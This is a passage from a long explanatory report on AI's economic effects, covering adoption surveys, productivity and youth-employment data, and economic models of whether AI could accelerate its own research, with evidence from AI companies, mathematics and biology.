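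The method should work for other tasks with a precise definition and thorough tests, such as moving an old payroll system to a new language. Many old systems have poor tests, though, and somebody would have to write better ones first. The method works much less well for a new product, because there is no old version to compare it with and the developers are still finding out what customers want. The port is also a single success that became famous because it was so fast. Nobody has counted the similar attempts that failed, so the port shows what is possible under good conditions but not how often such attempts succeed.

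## What adoption, jobs and national statistics show

Surveys, payroll records and national accounts cover successes like the Bun port as well as companies where AI failed and companies that never tried it. But many things besides AI affect these figures, and most of the figures are published months after the period they cover.

### How many companies use AI, and how much

Estimates of the share of American companies that use AI range from under 20% to nearly 80%. The low figure comes from the Census Bureau, which asks companies whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts this share at about 18% at the end of 2025. The high figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia around the same time. According to the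 NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), 69% of companies across the four countries and 78% of those in the United States used some form of AI.

Company size probably explains part of the gap. Large companies use AI more, but most companies are small. For example, an economy might have 90 companies with 5 workers each and 10 with 500 each. If 10 of the small ones and 9 of the large ones use AI, only 19% of companies use it, but 83% of workers are at a company that does. The share of workers is more relevant to the economy.

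The Census Bureau also changed its question about AI use in late 2025, so its older and newer figures are not comparable. Under the old question, the share of companies using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Under the new one, it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) for their jobs, up from 31% a year earlier, according to a February 2026 Economist article republished by Mint. But only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day, and people used it in just 5.7% of work hours in mid-2025. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. Only 7% reported more than five hours a week, according to *High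 hopes* in the newsletter klementoninvesting.

Chatbot use at work seems to depend a good deal on the employer. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations well suited to chatbots. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one on the job and 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, the shares were 93% and 28%. Some of that difference may arise because employers who are keen on AI attract workers who are also keen on it.

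In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their company's labour productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year, which is close to Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.3%. The American figure is almost 0.8 points a year, which is Aghion and Bunel's estimate for a boost the size of the internet's.

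These expectations deserve some caution. The survey also covered about 3,000 American employees, who expected a gain of only 0.9%. They thought AI would raise employment at their companies by 0.5%, while American executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2%. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains American executives perceive are larger than the gains in their companies' measured productivity. Similarly, METR's programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The executives' expectations could also be too low, because they may not know how much their staff use AI and they answered before the better models of 2026 came out.

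### What customers pay

Revenue is in some ways better evidence than survey answers, because customers had to spend money. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output.

The most recent revenue figures for the two largest developers are unaudited and come from anonymous sources. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion, compared with the more than $20 billion its finance chief gave for 2025. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. "Annualised" usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so neither company has earned these amounts in a year.

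If the reports are right, OpenAI's revenue more than tripled while the share of companies using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, rose by about a fifth. Some of that revenue comes from consumers, but existing business customers are probably also using AI much more than before. The surveys of hours, which mostly date from 2025, may therefore understate how heavily people use AI now.

The two companies' combined reported revenue is about $135 billion a year, less than half a percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from other countries. Revenue also measures what customers pay rather than what they gain. A customer that is still experimenting with AI may gain less than it pays, while one that has found a good use for it may gain many times more.

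### Why AI's effect on productivity is hard to isolate

Labour productivity growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours worked. The Tribune reports that in the third quarter of 2026, American output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours at 0.1%, so productivity grew at 3.6%. Anything that affects output or hours can change this figure, whether or not it is related to AI.

Building data centres raises GDP before anyone uses them. But much of the equipment inside them is imported, so it does not count towards GDP. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, statisticians subtract the $6 billion of imports, and GDP rises by $4 billion.

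Estimates of AI's contribution to growth can be greatly exaggerated if they don't subtract imports. The Economist quotes an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025, but notes that such calculations leave imports in. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) subtract imports in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* and find that AI-related investment still contributed meaningfully to growth from early 2025 to early 2026, though imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters. Their estimate includes all software and computers, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI.

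Changes in who is working can also raise average productivity without making anyone more productive. If 90 people each produce $100 an hour and 10 each produce $40, the average is $94. If five of the less productive workers leave, the average rises to about $96.80, a gain of 3%. Something like this may have happened in the United States, where tighter immigration policy removed workers from farming and construction, and temporary employment fell sharply. Keynes, in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, suggests that uncertainty about tariffs may also have discouraged companies from hiring.

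Economists can partly separate better methods from extra equipment with a standard formula:

labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + *α* × growth of capital per hour

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital owners. If *α* is one third and capital per hour grows by 3%, the extra capital adds one percentage point to labour productivity growth. The rest comes from growth in total factor productivity, which should include any gain from using AI to do the same work with fewer resources.

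The method can still miss some of AI's effects. Soto and colleagues warn that statisticians may credit AI's gains to capital instead of TFP, and that they often infer the output of services from revenue. If a law firm using AI does the same work and charges half as much, its revenue falls. Unless the price index captures the whole price cut, the firm will seem to have produced less. The method also misses gains when investment in reorganising companies goes uncounted, which causes the productivity J-curve.

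### Reading the American pickup

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, thinks AI's delayed productivity gains are starting to arrive. In early 2026 he estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and wrote that the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on data centres could explain much of the growth, and notes that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

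The official figures were lower than his estimate. He had relied partly on growth of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, but the government's first estimate for that quarter was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* puts the first official figure for 2025 productivity growth at 2.2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since raised it to 2.3%, and the 2024 figure to 3.2%, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 2.1%.

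Growth has slowed slightly since 2024, while AI use has risen quickly. One would not expect this if AI were the main reason for the pickup, although other causes could be hiding a growing contribution from AI.

The pickup in productivity also started too early for AI to explain it. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), dates it to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out and well before AI investment was large. He points instead to the unusually high numbers of people who changed jobs and started businesses during the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues similarly conclude that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far and that the recent improvement probably has earlier causes. They don't regard this as a forecast, and think large and lasting effects are likely.

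The San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity (TFP), which adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and machines, has grown only modestly since 2022. Using a statistical model, the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates a 57% chance that the economy had entered a period of fast productivity growth by the end of 2025 based on labour productivity, but only a 21% chance based on TFP. Labour productivity seems to have risen more because of extra equipment than because of better ways of working.

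The 1990s are a reason not to dismiss the higher figure. When the bank's economists ran their model using only data up to 1997, labour productivity again looked more promising than TFP, and a boom that lasted into the 2000s had already begun. But this is only one precedent, and economists remember it because the boom happened.

AI could still account for some of the current productivity growth. The Economist's article estimates that AI could have added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth in a year. It multiplies the rise in the share of work hours that involve AI, from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, by the productivity gains of 15 to 30% found in real-world studies. An effect of that size would explain a substantial part of the increase in annual productivity growth from 1.5% in the last business cycle to 2.2% in this one. But the article calls its estimate almost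 certainly too generous, because it assumes that people put all the time they save to good use.

Productivity figures for individual quarters do little to settle the question. Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Produktivität wächst im 3Q viel stärker als erwartet* (2026) reports that productivity grew 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, more than the 2.9% economists had expected. But the previous quarter's figure, published as 1.4% in September, was revised to 2.1% in November. That revision of 0.7 percentage points is as large as the whole improvement in productivity growth since the last business cycle.

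### Comparing industries

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be larger in industries that use it heavily. Syverson compared how much each industry added to American productivity growth in 2007–2019 and in 2019–2025. The contributions of industries that used more AI tended to rise more, but there were too few industries to rule out chance.

The main exception was retail, where productivity accelerated sharply despite fairly low AI use. Excluding retail makes the relationship between AI use and productivity acceleration more than twice as strong, but Syverson admits that doing so is risky. Retail is a large industry, and if its productivity could accelerate without much AI, the same may have happened in other industries.

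Keynes describes a more careful comparison by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. They asked workers how much time AI saved them, then compared each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's release with its 2015 to 2019 trend. Productivity growth had increased most in the industries where workers reported the largest savings, and the pattern became slightly stronger when the economists added another quarter of data. Comparing each industry with its own past matters because productivity in some industries, such as information, was already growing quickly before they had chatbots. But the reported time savings may be wrong, and innovative industries may have both adopted AI early and improved for other reasons.

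Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group than in the others, but no group's trend clearly changed. Tera Allas, an adviser at McKinsey, found no sign in British data that industries using AI were growing unusually fast. The St Louis result is the most encouraging of the four, but an economically important effect should eventually appear however economists group the industries.

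### Fewer jobs for beginners

Employment data could show AI's effects sooner than productivity data, because payroll companies know within weeks who has a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into five groups.

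Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%, so there is no sign of job losses across the economy.

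Companies appear to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they have. After 2022, young workers in occupations exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the fall was at least as large as for other young workers. National figures are consistent with this. The Tribune reported that layoffs held steady at 1.6 million in September 2026.

The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in youth employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Youth employment fell in the occupations where people handed tasks over, with no similar fall in the others. Interest rates or a glut of graduates would not obviously produce this pattern.

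Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed groups changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for some of these differences. It covers 22- to 25-year-olds at companies that have been in the data since 2018.

| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
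| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the result is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But the education adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. Without that adjustment, the estimate may attribute to AI the effects of other troubles of educated young workers, such as schooling they missed in the pandemic. The true figure could reasonably be at either end of the range.

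Remote work is a rival explanation for the link between AI exposure and employment, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link weakened greatly once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to their payroll records and found that the link remained. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the disagreement between the two datasets is unresolved.

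Two further problems weaken the case that AI caused the decline. Employment in exposed occupations had boomed early in the pandemic and was already falling before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that 13 points of the later 30-point decline reversed that boom and the other 17 went beyond it. The data sources also disagree. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's sample contains too many large companies to represent the whole country, so the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to all young Americans.

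### What happened at companies that adopted AI

A fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI is weak evidence about AI's effects if the companies that cut back on hiring were not using it. Humlum and Vestergaard could check this in Denmark because they linked their survey to official records of each worker's pay, hours and employer. They compared how these changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who did not. For example, if users' pay rose by 8% and non-users' by 7.5%, the estimated effect would be 0.5 percentage points.

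The estimated effects of chatbots on average earnings and hours were close to zero. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, chatbots had not changed either one by more than 2%, up or down. Early-career employment had fallen in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut their young staff any more than other workplaces had. This directly challenges the idea that AI caused the fall.

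The Danish evidence doesn't settle the American case. An employer may stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to do their work later, even if it has barely started using AI. The Danish data also end before coding agents became common in 2025, and the American gap has kept widening since.

Work can change without affecting total hours. Among Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some also had new work, such as checking what AI had written. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who had changed than for other workers. Too few users changed occupation to raise average earnings. Chatbots may not have caused these moves, since ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to look for better jobs.

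Total pay is growing more slowly than output. In the third quarter of 2026, the share of American business output that went to workers fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0% over the year, less than half as fast as productivity. Economists would expect workers' share to fall if machines were replacing them, but it had been declining for about two decades before ChatGPT.

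### Effects that GDP leaves out

GDP leaves out most of the benefit of free chatbots, and it can even fall when people use them in place of paid services. If someone gets a chatbot to explain a tax form instead of paying an adviser $100, they get the same help and keep the $100, but the adviser's lost fee lowers GDP until they spend the money on something else.

The value of free AI use that GDP leaves out could matter a lot to users and still be small relative to the economy. For free AI to be worth 1% of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion, 100 million people would each have to value it at $3,000 a year. Unpaid use is therefore unlikely to hide a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, though it could easily hide one as large as the productivity gains executives have reported so far.

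AI's power to persuade people has little connection with GDP, because persuading someone to donate only moves money from one person to another, and persuading someone to change their vote involves no money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a stated change of mind, because it costs the donor money. The study is a preprint, and its participants had agreed to take part, so they may have paid more attention than people who receive an unwanted message. It also doesn't measure how often people use AI to change elections.

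GDP also misses some of AI's effects on computer security. AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software, and it can help defenders find and repair the same weaknesses first. No statistic records the attacks that defenders prevent. When an attack succeeds, GDP will reflect a factory that has to close for a week, but not the harm to patients whose medical records become public. Counts of serious breaches would be a better measure, although victims often have reasons not to report them.

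## Whether AI speeds up research, including research on AI

Supporters of rapid transformation care most about AI speeding up research, an effect that national statistics would be slow to show. The economy would gain only once from automating bookkeeping, but AI that takes over AI research may produce better AI, which would then do the research better still. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

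*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees mostly agreed that AI would go from helping with research to doing it alone, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see the newest systems first but also have a greater stake in their success.

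In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask, more narrowly than Good did, whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stopped growing. They show that it might not, even if AI did all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

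### Effort against difficulty

In the standard economic model of research, the growth rate of technology rises with research effort and falls as ideas get harder to find. Let *A* be the level of technology, *R* the research effort and *g* the yearly growth rate of *A*:

*g* = *cR*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *c* is a constant and *λ* sets how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. *β* sets how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep growth constant.

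For technology to grow at a constant rate, *λ* times the growth rate of effort must equal *β* times the growth rate of technology, so technology grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as effort. This ratio is *r*, the long-run return to research in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, for which they used Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for the United States.

Now suppose that AI does some of the research, and that a 1% improvement in AI raises effective research effort by *f*%, with no extra people or hardware. Effort is then proportional to *A*^*f*, and the growth rate becomes

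*g* = *cA*^(*λf* − *β*)

Growth speeds up as AI improves if *λf* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if

*r* × *f* > 1

AI progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next improvement. Suppose AI software takes 12 months to double in quality. If each doubling makes the next one take twice as much work but lets the software work three times as fast, the second doubling takes 8 months and the third a little over 5. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Economists call this a singularity, though in reality some limit would stop it. If each doubling instead triples the work and only doubles the speed, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

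In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Then *f* is 1, and feedback sustains itself if *r* is above 1. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, we can judge this by checking whether algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. The research group Forethought concludes in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that they probably have. It thinks the first systems to fully automate AI development could then produce dramatically better ones within months.

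### What extra researchers cannot replace

Forethought measured research effort by the number of people in the field, but researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments. The world's stock of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If bigger experiments account for part of past progress, adding AI researchers without adding chips will achieve less than Forethought's comparison suggests.

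Nobody knows how much less. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive. A direct experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

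Some research also can't start until other research is finished. If progress grew only with the square root of the number of researchers (*λ* = 0.5), a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast. This problem may not show up when the number of researchers grows slowly, because people have time to divide up the work. A company that switched on a million AI researchers at once could have most of them waiting for the same few results.

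Better algorithms may need bigger computers too. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, training methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If many improvements help only large models, a company that stopped building bigger models would benefit less from its own discoveries.

AI is also likely to improve only some parts of its own development. If training a model involves two steps of equal cost and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves, and the other step then limits further progress. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They think the biggest early gains will probably come where results are easy to verify, such as in making a model run more efficiently, rather than in designing new kinds of model.

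For the same reason, AI could become far better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at the work most companies need. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. This would make AI's abilities even more uneven, with rapid progress in mathematics and software and slow progress in messier fields.

### One co-author, two results

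Anton Korinek co-developed one model in which faster research has little effect by 2030 and another in which it can lead to explosive growth. The models are based on different assumptions about what AI can do.

In the Anthropic scenarios, by Korinek and colleagues, research receives the same share of GDP with AI as without it, so AI increases research only by making the economy richer. If GDP is 5% higher, research effort is 5% higher, which raises a 1% growth rate of technology to about 1.05% at most. In the extreme scenario, research effort in 2030 is about a third higher than it would be without AI. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but this takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% higher. In all three scenarios, the extra research adds well under 1% to labour productivity.

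The model cannot show self-improvement, because each scenario fixes in advance how good AI will be. In the model, new ideas make people more productive but do not improve AI, so Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. The small number is therefore a fair estimate of what a richer economy's larger research budget could do in a few years, but it is not evidence against an intelligence explosion.

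*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Roughly, this happens when their combined strength exceeds 1, so a technological loop of 0.6 and an economic loop of 0.5 would each fade alone but together produce explosive growth.

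In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields led to a singularity within six years. The 5% is modest, but full automation of software research is a very large assumption. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Supporters of the bounded-growth view would doubt that AI can take over tasks that quickly.

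Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself once AI has automated the research. The estimates, which are judgements rather than measurements, are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for building more chips. The loop most likely to sustain acceleration also appears to be the slowest, since a company can change its software in a day but needs years to build a chip factory.

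### What the laboratories report about themselves

Most evidence on whether the feedback has begun comes from the AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

Anthropic was more cautious about speed in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The two statements are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with the other 74%, but people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of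 its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

Anthropic's figures get smaller as they get closer to actual progress, much as they did for software projects in general.

| What Anthropic measured or judged | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by spring 2026 | More code is not the same as more progress |
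| Staff's estimate of their own productivity | About 4 times | People often overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Overall speed of AI research | Faster, but less than 2 times | The company is judging itself |

Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also compared Claude with its researchers at deciding what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, while models released in 2025 had matched the researchers. This comparison is more relevant to self-improvement than a count of lines of code, because choosing good experiments saves scarce computing power. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and a single decision is much easier to assess than a research programme that lasts months.

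OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Naam reads OpenAI's chart of real research tasks as roughly flat, which is hard to reconcile with rapidly accelerating research.

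OpenAI had also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to writing code with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows the company finds AI worth paying for, but not whether its research produces more as a result. Outsiders may soon have even less evidence to judge by. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at AI research for their own use.

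### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the available figures whether *r* × *f* is above 1. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set *r* at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency raises the ECI by about 7 points, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The feedback therefore sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

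Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by 15% for the feedback to be self-sustaining. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the average gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. An average of 15% would have made them about 11 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

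They call this a very rough calculation, and its result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. The table repeats the calculation for four of the published estimates they cite, assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research, *r* | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
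| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But the fourfold productivity figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would equal only about 4% per point, which is too low in every row. Research effort has also probably grown faster than threefold lately, now that companies use so much AI for coding, which would raise the threshold.

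An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over only the last four points, the current gain would be about 17% per point, above the threshold in three of the four rows. The best test would be a randomised trial inside an AI company, with some teams using the newest model and others the previous one, but no company has published such a trial.

Forecasters disagree too, partly because they are answering different questions. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among highly accurate general forecasters was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, progress might not accelerate, because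 the successor could take just as long to build.

### Two research questions from start to finish

An independent test suggests that AI still lacks some of the skills that research requires beyond engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

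Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a question. Still, the result fits the other evidence. AI can now build and run experiments, which used to take up much of a researcher's time, but it is less reliable at interpreting the results. If people still have to do that, it will limit how much research can speed up, however little time the engineering takes.

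### Mathematics moves fastest

One would expect AI to speed up research in mathematics first, because mathematics needs no laboratory and computers can check its proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. They include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem.

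Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even when a computer has checked a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem mathematicians had in mind. If an expert needed a week to read each manuscript, all 722 would take one person about 15 years. The number of new theorems will remain unclear until mathematicians have done more of this checking.

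Even so, the pace is remarkable. One of OpenAI's results narrowed down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. The Riemann Hypothesis implies any result of that kind, so Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis, if correct, superseded OpenAI's result in less than seven weeks. Compressing decades of progress into a few years no longer sounds far-fetched in mathematics.

The effect on the economy is less clear. The Foundation for American Innovation essay accepts that AI might keep multiplying research findings, but argues that production would still run into diminishing returns.

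### Biology has to wait for results

In biology it can be hard to tell how much AI contributed. On 23 September, according to Reuters, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have noticed something the group had missed. But if the group had already done most of the work, the discovery shows that AI can help finish a project, and is weak evidence of how long a whole project would take with AI.

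Drug development shows why faster discovery may take years to matter. Suppose it takes five years to find a promising molecule and seven more to test it in people. If AI cut the first stage to six months, the drug would arrive after seven and a half years instead of twelve. That would be a large improvement, but the whole process would be only 1.6 times as fast, even with a first stage ten times as fast. A molecule that AI proposed in late 2026 would reach patients in the mid-2030s.

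AI could also help by choosing better molecules to test. If one drug in ten now gets through its trials and AI raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many successful drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. But starting from one in ten, better choices could multiply the number of successful drugs by at most ten, and only if no drug ever failed. Amodei expects AI to increase the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold. New medicines would almost certainly not arrive ten times as often without more trials or shorter ones, which depend on patients, hospitals and regulators as well as on AI.

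## What would tell the views apart

An observation is evidence for one view over another only if it is more likely on the first view than on the second. Drug trials take years, so people who think AI will transform medicine and people who doubt it both expect no drug that AI proposed in 2026 to be in pharmacies yet. The absence of such drugs therefore doesn't favour either view.

Suppose someone thinks the rapid-transformation view has a 30% chance of being right and its rivals have the other 70%. Growth statistics for 2026 then turn out flat. If flat statistics this early had an 80% chance on the rapid view and a 95% chance on its rivals, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

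(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.905 ≈ 27%

The table repeats the calculation for other observations, starting from 30% each time. The chances are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

| Observation | Chance on the rapid view | Chance on its rivals | New belief in the rapid view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat growth in 2026 | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| Models keep beating benchmarks, and the rivals are bounded growth and slow diffusion | 95% | 85% | 32% |
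| Models keep beating benchmarks, and the only rival is capability scepticism | 95% | 40% | 50% |
| Growth above 5% in 2028 | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| No growth above 5% in 2028 | 60% | 95% | 21% |
| Growth still flat in 2030 | 20% | 90% | 9% |

The argument that nothing has happened yet is weak in 2026 but would be strong in 2030. The fact that AI systems keep beating benchmarks is good evidence against the view that they can't improve, but it does little to answer the view that hospitals and law firms will be slow to use them. A boom in 2028 would change more minds than the lack of one, because almost nobody outside the rapid view expects it.

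If companies are slow to reorganise, that alone will keep every quarter flat. Several flat quarters in a row are therefore not independent evidence, and multiplying together the evidence from each one would count the same cause many times.

### What both sides expect before 2029

In July 2025 some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists what they agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three of the *AI 2027* authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini.

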